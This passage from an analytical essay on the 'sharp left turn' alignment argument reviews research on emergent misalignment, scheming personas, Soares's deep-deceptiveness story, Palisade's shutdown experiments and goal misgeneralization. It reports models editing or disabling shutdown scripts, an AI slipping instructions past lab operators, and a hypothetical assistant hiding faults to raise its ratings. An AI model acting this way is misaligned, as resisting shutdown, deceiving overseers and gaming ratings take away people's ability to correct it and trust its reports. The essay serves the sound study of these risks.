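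### Characters learned in pretraining

Some fine-tuning does undo alignment without anyone intending it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

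Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, explained it to Qureshi (2026) in terms of characters. A chatbot's underlying model is playing the character of an assistant. An assistant that is malicious about Python but kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange character, and the pretraining data would have contained nobody like it. A generally malicious character is much more familiar. When the training examples show the assistant doing something malicious, it is easier for the model to make the whole character malicious.

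In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's life, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and to express his political views. The training examples left politics out, so the model must have learned those views in pretraining.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a general account on such results. It compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. Preference training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and each new training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If that is right, an aligned chatbot can still produce the other characters, and bad training can lead it to act as one of them.

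In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for these characters inside the models, using a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features. The feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was one they call a toxic persona. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Emergent misalignment appeared even in models without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

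Nadaf intervened more directly on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he found internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, and adding them to the model without that fine-tuning raised it as high as 45.4%. However, the model had already been through instruction training, so the experiment can't establish that the directions came from pretraining. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

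The link to pretraining text is weaker than the talk of characters suggests. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Tice and colleagues found that all four of their main models became emergently misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the data, more of the unwanted behaviour in pretraining made misalignment spread further from a hard task but made little difference for an easy one.

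*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with an alternative explanation. Training may produce broad misalignment because the training algorithm can find a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made bad character could make the broad solution easier to find, but the alternative explanation doesn't require such a character.

Emergent misalignment isn't quite reversion. The fine-tuned model adopts one character that pretraining may have made available, whereas a base model has no settled character. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned models' scores usually differed from those of the pretrained model, although the models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict their scores afterwards. The cause is also different,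 because the new examples actively push the model towards a bad character.

Attempts to repair these models fit better with the idea that later training covers an older disposition without removing it. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with only a few hundred harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models which had learned to write insecure code, and then had corrective training, did much better on standard tests and still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original coding task. Evans described a model that had learned to give poisonous recipes only for seafood. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. An old disposition can therefore survive later training and return in certain contexts, though in these experiments it came from fine-tuning.

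### Timing and competence

Reversion doesn't account well for when the sharp-left-turn argument expects alignment to fail, or for how competent it expects the AI to be afterwards.

None of the failures described so far needed a gain in capability. The pigs drifted while doing a familiar job, and the language models changed because someone trained them on bad examples. A gain in capability might still set off reversion, either because developers used further training to produce the gain or because the gain took the AI into situations that preference training hadn't covered. But a weak model would revert too if it had the same training or met equally unfamiliar situations. Developers would then see the failure early, in systems that couldn't do much harm, and could practise fixing it. Soares is worried about a failure that developers can't practise fixing in weak systems.

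Reverting to a base model would also tend to make an AI less coherent, according to a reader's comment on a post by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal about whether AI systems drift into misalignment. The reader expects that breaking a model's fine-tuning would move it back towards its base model and lead to some incoherent bad behaviour rather than misaligned goals.

The scores from Tice and colleagues give some support to this. Their base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. To take over from its developers, a model would presumably have to make many misaligned choices in a row. If each choice were independent, a model that chose the misaligned action 45% of the time would do so ten times in a row in about one of every 3,000 attempts.

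In a real conversation, the choices wouldn't be independent. A model that has begun to play a schemer will tend to keep doing so, because that is the most plausible continuation of the text. This strengthens the case that reversion is a serious danger.

### Could it revert to a schemer?

Pretraining text contains many scheming AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that preference training had rewarded this response. They also report that AI assistants early in preference training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

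A base model may therefore have no stable goal of its own and still play a character that has one. If the model is highly capable, the character could be too, and it could work out for itself that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. It is an open question whether a language model also has agency of its own behind the character, but a scheming character might be dangerous even if the model has none. Clymer and colleagues ran small drift experiments that were inconclusive, but they say that most misalignment seen so far looks like either characters from pretraining or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded.

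*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests how such a character could appear only once an AI became much more capable. Pretraining text overwhelmingly shows existing chatbots as aligned, while its discussions of future superintelligent AIs focus on misalignment. A model could learn to expect good behaviour from ordinary assistants and bad behaviour from superintelligent ones. Preference training might never correct the second expectation, because the model would give the same good answers with or without it as long as it believed it was an ordinary assistant. Once it recognized that it had become superintelligent, it might act as it expected a superintelligent AI to act.

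This version fits the sharp left turn much better than ordinary reversion does, since the model would pass its tests and then fail because of its new abilities. Calling it reversion stretches the term, though, because no earlier behaviour returns. The model's expectations stay the same while its situation changes, which makes the failure look more like goal misgeneralization.

It also depends on the turn being fairly abrupt. If AI develops gradually, *Alignment midtraining for animals* predicts that evidence about the behaviour of current systems will outweigh the stories when a model forms its expectations about the next generation. The models in the emergent-misalignment experiments changed character because of what their training examples implied about them, not because they had become more capable.

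If scheming characters were the whole problem, developers would have a response with fairly small drawbacks. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 9% and lowered average performance on tests of ability by two to four percentage points. That wouldn't address Soares's worry about the incentive to survive, though.

Reversion is therefore best treated as a separate risk that could sometimes contribute to a sharp left turn. Reverting to a character with bad aims could give a model the unintended goal that the argument requires, but the argument would work just as well with an unintended goal from any other source. If a few hundred bad examples can undo a chatbot's safety training, that is a good reason to worry about who gets to fine-tune it. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot would turn on its developers if it became more capable.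 Similarly, if the safety training held up under harmless fine-tuning, that wouldn't show that a more capable version would be safe.

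## How would instrumental incentives defeat trained restraints?

Instrumental override requires an AI capable enough to notice that a restraint hinders its goals. Unlike reversion, it should therefore happen when the AI gains new abilities, as the sharp-left-turn argument predicts.

### The chess robot and the tax return

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these incentives years before anyone built a large language model. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It will try to stay switched on for the same reason as Yudkowsky's coffee-fetching robot, and it will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies drives and says that sufficiently advanced AIs will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

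In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't call that a drive. Likewise, an AI could act to avoid being switched off because it saw that being off would hinder its goal, without having any feelings about it.

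Agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. A million pounds would help almost anyone with almost any project, but few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people care about other things too. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. He thinks such exceptions matter much less for a superintelligent AI with no rivals, because it could get resources so easily. Even an AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recount the paperclips, if nothing else would serve its goal better.

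Bostrom also describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation gets it more digits, and stops once it expects to get more by destroying humanity. Its goal is the same throughout, and its behaviour changes because it has better options.

### How a restraint loses

Developers can train an AI not to resist them, but Soares expects the AI's general reasoning to override that reflex. Omohundro had already made a similar argument about AIs that improve their own code. Suppose developers made such an AI feel sick whenever it considered changing itself. Omohundro expects the AI to look for ways around this revulsion. It might build a second AI to do the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of its own code and make the changes there.

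Omohundro's AI works around its revulsion on purpose, but in 2023 Soares described how an AI could get round a restraint without intending to, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. In his story, an AI designs experiments for a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that something inside it shuts down any thought that might lead to deception.

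The AI notices that the laboratory responds slowly to long instructions. The operators read them carefully and sometimes reject them, but the AI can't consider this because its training blocks thoughts about how to get past the operators. It can still think about delays. It has no memory of rejected instructions, so it extrapolates from the delays it remembers and decides that a very long message has more than a 1% chance of tying up the laboratory for 200 years. Its training has also made it very careful about large accidents, so it tries to work out which messages cause delays. That line of thought gets too close to deception, so it keeps stalling.

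Another process in the AI, which restarts stalled work, treats this as an ordinary fault. It translates the situation into an abstract network and searches for a route through it, a method that has worked on other problems. The resulting plan is to send a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. In effect, the AI has learned how to slip its instructions past the operators. Nothing blocked the plan because the training against deception never covered the abstract networks that the AI uses for strategy games and network routing. Later the AI investigates why it couldn't think of the plan directly and starts repairing the fault.

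Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI thoughts to be stranger. He wants to show that no single step in it was deceptive. Whether deceiving the operators would help with a task is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts can discover that one in many ways. He compares preventing this discovery to preventing an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Flat-Earth tracts might work on a simple AI, but one that understood trigonometry could measure the planet from shadows in two Egyptian cities, as Eratosthenes did. Developers couldn't rule that out without making the AI bad at trigonometry.

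Training an AI against obvious deception barely reduces its ability, but training it never to combine its methods in new ways would cripple it. Soares also uses this combining of methods to explain how gradual training could end in a sudden failure. Each method develops slowly on problems where it does no harm, and the deception appears only when the AI first combines the methods, so there may be no early, weak version for developers to find and train away.

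One reader of a draft wondered why the AI's easiest way around the block would be as exotic as a network search, and Soares thought the question was fair. Another reader suggested a much more general check that would translate every plan back into ordinary terms, test whether it was deceptive, and also reject plans for getting around the check. An AI with that check would have avoided the failure in the story. Soares doesn't call such a check impossible, but he says it would take far more understanding of the AI's mind than most people who propose training against deception seem to expect.

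### When the restraint is part of the goal

The most useful reply to Soares starts from how the AI in the story uses its ingenuity: all of it goes to getting the biology done and none to staying honest. If the AI also wanted to be honest, and still wanted to after thinking it over, it would use its ingenuity for that too. It might search its own plans for anything that could mislead the operators, and be glad to find it in time.

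Shah's simplified program uses a metric M to score the predicted results of every plan, then carries out the best one. One way its developers could add honesty is to put a filter in front that deletes any plan it recognizes as deceptive. M would stay the same, so deceptive plans would still score well, and the program would carry out the best plan that got through the filter. A program that considered more plans, or had more ways of representing them, would be more likely to find a deceptive one that the filter missed.

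Alternatively, the developers could build honesty into M, so that a plan scores badly whenever the world model W predicts that it will mislead someone. It would then no longer matter how the program represented the plan. A more accurate W would also make the program more honest, because W would better predict who would be misled.

Greater capability therefore weakens the filter and strengthens the honest metric. Instrumental incentives defeat a trained restraint only if the restraint, like the filter, is not something the AI cares about.

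The AI would also have to care enough about honesty. If M trades honesty off against results, a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan whose results outweigh the lie. The AI would have to care about the right thing, too. If it cares only about never stating a falsehood, it can still mislead people with true statements. Its restraint would then hold without doing what the developers wanted, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization.

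An AI that cares about one restraint won't necessarily have the others. A reader of Soares's story worried more about an AI with a considered desire to be helpful than about one with mere habits, because if asked to stop, the first might answer that it had thought it over and disagreed. Such an AI could be completely honest while refusing to shut down. To be corrigible, it would also have to care about accepting correction.

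### Could an AI do original research without these strategies?

Instrumental override also requires an AI that uses convergent instrumental strategies. Soares thinks any AI capable of important original research will use them. In late 2022 he debated this at length with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2023) wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed.

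They agreed to call an AI dangerous if it is powerful, uses convergent instrumental strategies and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as making and releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that developers are likely to produce such an AI if they push AIs towards ever more creative feats and reward them mainly for results. AIs trained this way would learn those strategies, and would learn to avoid terrible actions only where an overseer would catch them.

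Karnofsky therefore proposed a training method he considered much safer. Developers scale up GPT-3, a language model from 2020, about a thousandfold, and the proposal assumes that pretraining enables it to do the work of a leading alignment researcher. They then use perhaps ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one such researcher, whom the discussion calls Alice. Alice uses some instrumental strategies but doesn't do terrible things, so both men thought a fully faithful imitation would be safe. If this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think humanity needed major advances in safety research.

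Soares expected the method to fail. He pictures the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers that gain influence when they help it predict text. At first they learn facts such as Alice's favourite colour, or that when she finishes examining one artificial neuron she moves on to the next. These patterns stop helping when Alice has examined every neuron and has to decide what to do next, because nobody has been in her position before. The model might then wander, perhaps examining the first neuron again. To do better, it needs patterns that work in many unfamiliar situations. These are convergent instrumental strategies, such as getting a general picture of the problem, keeping its options open and removing obstacles.

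He also thinks original research requires reflection on one's aims. A researcher whose plan has failed has to ask what the plan was meant to achieve and whether another plan could achieve it. Soares finds it hard to separate this from reconsidering one's larger aims, as people do when they decide that they never really cared about something. An AI that did enough of this could end up wanting things that neither Alice nor its developers would recognize. He means that it would develop new concepts and ways of thinking, not that it would rewrite its own code.

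He thinks avoiding terrible actions would be harder to learn. Human writing has many examples of people pursuing strategies, but far fewer that show how a decent person would act with the power to conquer the world. Alice's ordinary good behaviour is also weak evidence of her goals, since an Alice who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't rob people either. Experience would correct a badly learned strategy but not a badly learned scruple, just as it corrects beliefs but not goals. Scruples also get in the way of the strategies, which creates steady pressure to find ways to follow their letter but not their spirit.

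Soares was about 85% confident in this conclusion, based on an imaginary game in which he names a way for the AI to go wrong and an opponent names training data that would have prevented it. When he played both sides in his head, his side kept winning, but he admitted that the real game would be hard to judge because the players make everything up. Karnofsky thought that someone who had worked through the details might reasonably be 70% confident, but he didn't trust that Soares had thought about it as well as he believed he had.

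Karnofsky disagreed for two main reasons. He thought that avoiding obviously terrible actions required far less than sharing all of humanity's values, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to achieve it. He also thought that research ability could be much narrower than Soares imagined. A system could be stupid in many ways and not especially reflective, and still do excellent alignment research. His understanding of creative work didn't include the dramatic strategic moves that Soares described, and he had the impression that several machine-learning researchers had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it.

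I think Karnofsky's second reason is the better one, partly because Soares's list of strategies covers very different things. Getting a general picture of a problem is useful for almost any goal, and so is seizing a data centre, but a researcher can be very good at the first without any tendency towards the second. One commenter suspected Soares of conflating harmless convergent strategies with worrying ones. Soares could reply that a pattern for removing obstacles is general, and that an operator will eventually be an obstacle. That is plausible if the AI applies the pattern to its whole situation, but much less plausible if it applies the pattern only to the mathematics it is working on.

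A later reviewer on the discussion's page is more critical of Karnofsky, arguing that even purely mental work involves planning how to think and reflecting on one's methods. The reviewer adds that Alice, with unlimited power, might do terrible things in some circumstances, so Karnofsky seems to rely on the imitation being too poor to reproduce this. The reviewer doubts that an imitation can be good enough to be useful without also being good enough to be dangerous.

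### Large collections of heuristics

Another objection is that AIs don't have to be strategic, even though human researchers are. According to one critic, even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, should have made Soares take seriously the possibility that a big enough collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, can do human-level intellectual work without being part of any long-term plan. The same critic doubted that the usual training method would teach a model to seize computing power, because the method calculates each small improvement as if the computer running the model were fixed. Pretraining would therefore not reward a model for being able to hack its computer.

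A defender of Soares answered that his view never implied that GPT-4 would hack its computer. Soares expects thinking that is good enough to advance research to be dangerous, but he expected the thinking behind the language models of the time to be neither that good nor dangerous. This distinction answers the charge that he made a failed prediction. It also makes his view harder to test, because someone could always say that a harmless system hadn't yet done the right kind of research.

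Karnofsky and Soares tried to agree on a better test of their disagreement. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if everyone was still alive and AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 were doing really useful alignment research, while still being silly in many ways and showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. At a minimum, an AI would have to be the main contributor to a paper about as good as the 20th percentile of a list of recent alignment work. The paper would have to show real engagement with the problem, and many lesser papers wouldn't count. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but did nothing comparable in alignment.

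Soares accepted that this kind of evidence might settle the matter, but he expected disagreement over what counted, since he considers much admired alignment research hopeless. Neither of them could suggest a similar test for whether an AI had learned to avoid terrible actions robustly. Soares thought an AI that had learned this would behave differently from one that hadn't only in situations too exotic to set up in advance.

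### Can training make an AI care?

If developers punish an AI for deceiving them, they are also punishing it for getting caught. It could improve its score by learning to be honest or by learning to hide its deception. Even if the AI does come to want to be honest, it may not endorse that desire when it reflects. Most people enjoy ice cream, but some are glad they like it and others see the craving as a nuisance to overcome, and an AI could see its desire to be honest either way.

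Timing is also a problem. An AI can have a considered commitment to honesty only if it understands itself and its situation well and is fairly consistent in what it wants. Those are some of the abilities that make an AI dangerous, so developers might have an AI capable of escaping before they have one capable of that commitment. Optimists reply that such an immature AI should be much easier to contain than a superintelligence, and that ordinary trained habits could keep it behaving well until it could form a considered commitment. The habits would still have to last until then, and the AI might notice their weaknesses as soon as it could reflect on them.

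Language models, however, are already good at recognizing what people would consider terrible. One proposal is to have an AI regularly summarize its plans and ask a language model whether most people or relevant experts would object. Its proposer acknowledged that this works only if the AI honestly wants the answer. But developers wouldn't have to list every forbidden action in advance, because an AI that wanted to avoid such actions could use the language model to identify them.

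Neither side has shown what training will do. Soares gives good reasons to think that rewarding good behaviour won't automatically make an AI care about it, and his argument about missing training data is serious for a system whose situation is unprecedented. But people get their scruples from an ordinary upbringing that never covers the chance to conquer the world, and some of them would still turn that chance down, though others wouldn't.

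### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. In a larger set of experiments later that year, some models interfered in as many as 97% of runs under certain conditions. They interfered more often when told in the prompt that they would never run again.

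Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions caused the interference. A model told both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down has conflicting orders, and it might reasonably guess that the problems matter more. When they stated plainly that accepting shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering with shutdown completely.

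Ambiguity seems to explain much of the behaviour, though perhaps not why o3 sometimes disobeyed a direct instruction to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming had rewarded models for getting round obstacles. If so, they could have resisted shutdown out of habit, without working out that survival is useful. Staying on also gained them only a few more easy problems. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do if it had a lot to lose.

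They fit the condition on restraints fairly well. A language model takes much of its goal from its instructions, so the clearer prompt made accepting shutdown part of what the model was trying to do, and the resistance disappeared. Some people find this encouraging, because if developers can state constraints in ordinary language and say that they come before the task, better models should understand them better. Others reply that an AI doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous, because with almost any goal it's given, it could work out each time that staying on and gaining resources would help. That reply seems right about instructions that don't mention shutdown, but it is less convincing where the instructions put accepting shutdown first, unless the model only appears to adopt them.

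### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to the whole style of reasoning. He thinks pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof that AI will seek power. People who don't build AI systems every day, he writes, underestimate how often tidy stories turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how training in millions of environments will generalize. He thinks the argument assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, and gives what he considers a more moderate account of how it could arise.

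Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that the essay he is discussing doesn't engage with the actual arguments, deals only with modest capability gains, and then seems to assume that progress mostly stops. That matters because the sharp-left-turn argument is about abilities that go far beyond training.

Another critic answered more directly that power-seeking is a useful strategy in markets, games, biology and computer security, none of which depend on how anyone trains a language model. An AI that never used such strategies would be too weak for the ambitious jobs people want it to do. Even if someone built a powerful AI that didn't use them, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

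The claim about weakness is doubtful. A programming agent could follow the argument that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the program, find no fault in it, and go on writing code, because its training shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code exists. Human experts often work like this, recognizing a good move without deriving it from their goals. The critic pointed to the most competitive fields, where people who reason from goals to means tend to win. Someone else could well build a stronger AI, but that is a claim about what people will do, and it wouldn't explain why the first AI's restraints had failed.

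Amodei is right that the incentives don't make power-seeking inevitable, but his point about complexity doesn't refute Soares's argument. The AI in Soares's laboratory story has no single overriding goal. It has many processes, each working on a small task, and together they get around the restraint because none of them is aimed at upholding it. A complex mind is safer only if the many things it cares about include honesty and accepting correction, which complexity alone doesn't guarantee.

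*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, by a writer who was about to join Anthropic, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange, inhuman motives might still turn down chances to take power. But it says that relying on this with AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, and that developers who end up relying on it with early systems should end that dependence as quickly as they can.

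## Can alignment fail while the AI's goals stay the same?

Alignment could also fail while the AI keeps the goals it learned in training. In November 2022, Krakovna and her colleagues published a second post about the sharp left turn, on a plan that relies on a well-meaning AI to protect its own goals as it becomes more capable. A reader commented that the plan missed the main danger. The reader expected the AI to keep pursuing its old goals but stop doing what people wanted, because doing so had never been the best way to achieve those goals.

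Suppose an AI assistant maintains a company's software, and its operators rate its work. The operators want software that runs well, but the assistant has learned to seek high ratings. The table gives invented scores for three things the assistant might do.

| Action | How well the software runs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a fault | 2 | 2 |
| Repair the fault | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the fault from the operators | 2 | 10 |

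During training, the assistant isn't skilled enough to hide faults, so it can only ignore them or repair them. Repairing is best for both goals, so its behaviour doesn't show the operators which goal it has. Once it learns to hide faults, its goal is still the same, but hiding now gets the best ratings, because software that never seems to break looks better than software that needed a repair.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the general condition. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing what to do) are optimal for both under all the conditions that training includes. Because both goals fit the training equally well, it may produce an agent with the right goal or one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside those conditions. Which goal the agent learns depends on which one the training method produces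 more easily.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a route.

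The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill, but its goal seemed to be moving right, which in training had always led to the coin. The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted in every training level, so the failure didn't come from rewarding the wrong thing.

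The agent could instead have learned to look for the wall, but further experiments suggested that it had learned to move right. The phrase "the agent's goal" is still slightly misleading, because the component that chose the agent's moves and the component that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where the red line was in its way. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the researchers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the agent could not have learned which from the training levels.

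In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that having an adversary choose the training levels also helps. The adversary looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could have, which tend to be levels where the right and wrong goals require different actions.

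These remedies work if someone can build a situation that reveals which goal the AI has learned. Moving a coin in a game is easy and safe, but it is neither easy nor safe to test whether an AI would escape its developers' control by giving it a real chance to do so. A simulated chance may not convince a capable AI.

### When new skill causes the failure

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin themselves, whereas in the sharp-left-turn argument the AI's own growing abilities put it in unfamiliar situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues built a small example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), in which an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees. The trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave most of them alone when they are scarce.

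At first the agent was so bad at chopping that its world usually had ten trees standing, the maximum. Getting better at chopping always earned it more, so its experience was equally consistent with chopping sustainably and with chopping as fast as possible. Once it was skilled, it cut down every tree in most of the copies of its world that the researchers were running, then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to hold back when six or fewer trees were left. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

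The agent failed because it had become more capable, as Soares expects an AI to do after the turn. The example also supports Yudkowsky's point about mistakes that nobody survives, since the agent learned to avoid its mistake only where it could survive making it. But the agent was very simple and didn't understand what it was doing. It couldn't have predicted that it would run out of trees, which even a weak language model could do today.

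An agent can go wrong even when its training isn't perfectly ambiguous about the goal. In another game that Shah and colleagues designed, apples earned points, monsters cost points, and shields earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into them. An agent trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields in longer games after it had destroyed all the monsters. In training it had earned points for apples and nothing for shields, which was enough information to distinguish the goal of earning points from the goal of collecting shields. Longer training games fixed the problem.

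Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent can do what its designers intended in the new setting but behaves as if it had some other goal. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Langosco and colleagues also judge from behaviour, by asking whether it looks more like the pursuit of some reward than the output of an unoptimized device. The experiments therefore show that competent behaviour can come to fit the wrong goal, but not that the agent had that goal all along and kept it unchanged.

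The claim that the AI's old goals persist goes further than the evidence supports. Before the tree-chopping agent became skilled, its behaviour fitted a range of goals, and it may have had no definite goal within that range. Soares describes something similar when he writes of misalignments that an AI hadn't previously noticed in itself. Neither case involves goals drifting, but the AI may not have had a definite old goal to keep.

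### What happens in language models

Shah and colleagues also found mild cases in language models. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. They also report that InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave informative answers even when the information was harmful.

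These models are weak by current standards, and Gopher's question is more of a quirk than a goal. The coin game is still the usual illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the idea. But more recent work finds the same underlying problem in language models. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model can learn the wrong motivation even for situations like those in its training, because the training examples fit several motivations.

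Alignment midtraining is an attempt to fix this. Before preference training, developers train the model on text that sets out the principles or character they want, so that it interprets the later examples as intended. In the experiments, midtraining changed what the models learned from later examples and improved their behaviour in cases the examples hadn't covered. But it was less effective when a behaviour was only described, with no direct examples in either stage of training. That is a serious limit for behaviours such as turning down real power, which developers can write stories about but can't easily let a model practise.

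Training meant to repair a misaligned model can be ambiguous too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which further fine-tuning corrected misaligned models in chat-like settings but not outside them. If all the corrective examples are chats, a model that learns "behave well in chats" will get the same score as one that learns "behave well".

### Does alignment generalize further?

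Millidge (in a 2024 post) and Pope argue, contrary to Yudkowsky's central claim, that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. An AI that understood people's preferences could apply them to new cases, and could ask or act cautiously when unsure.

This argument is much more plausible for language models than for the CoinRun agent, which learned from screen pixels and had no concept of anyone valuing coins. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* points out that language models already understand human values well, at least as people express them in words. The commenter adds that the models' trained good behaviour carries over to requests they almost certainly never encountered in training, although they are sometimes overzealous. Another reader, replying to Byrnes, argues that behaviour governed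 by concepts should generalize well, since the purpose of a concept is to cover new cases.

Knowing what people want is an ability, and the dispute is about whether the AI will act on that knowledge. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want it to want is not the main obstacle. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned".

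Commenting on Krakovna's second post, one reader suggested that an AI built to make money by trading could be perfectly safe if it noticed that money was only a means for people to satisfy their preferences. Another replied that this skips the crucial step, in which the AI chooses between making money and satisfying people's preferences. In this reader's view, the AI could understand why its developers had wanted money and still prefer making money to satisfying those preferences.

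Yudkowsky's claim and Millidge and Pope's reversed one are less contradictory than they sound, because they compare different things. Millidge and Pope compare how far people's judgments reach with how far their abilities do. Yudkowsky compares an AI's abilities with its motivation to act on those judgments. Even if people had sound opinions about every new technology an AI might invent, and the AI knew all those opinions, it might not be motivated to act on them once it had other ways to get what it wanted.

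There is some evidence that models can learn a broad motivation from narrow training, but that motivation can be bad as well as good. Some models became generally malicious after training on a few thousand examples of insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and that it was generally more severe in larger models. If larger models generalize more broadly from their training, both good training and mistakes in training should affect more of their behavior.

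### Byrnes's reply

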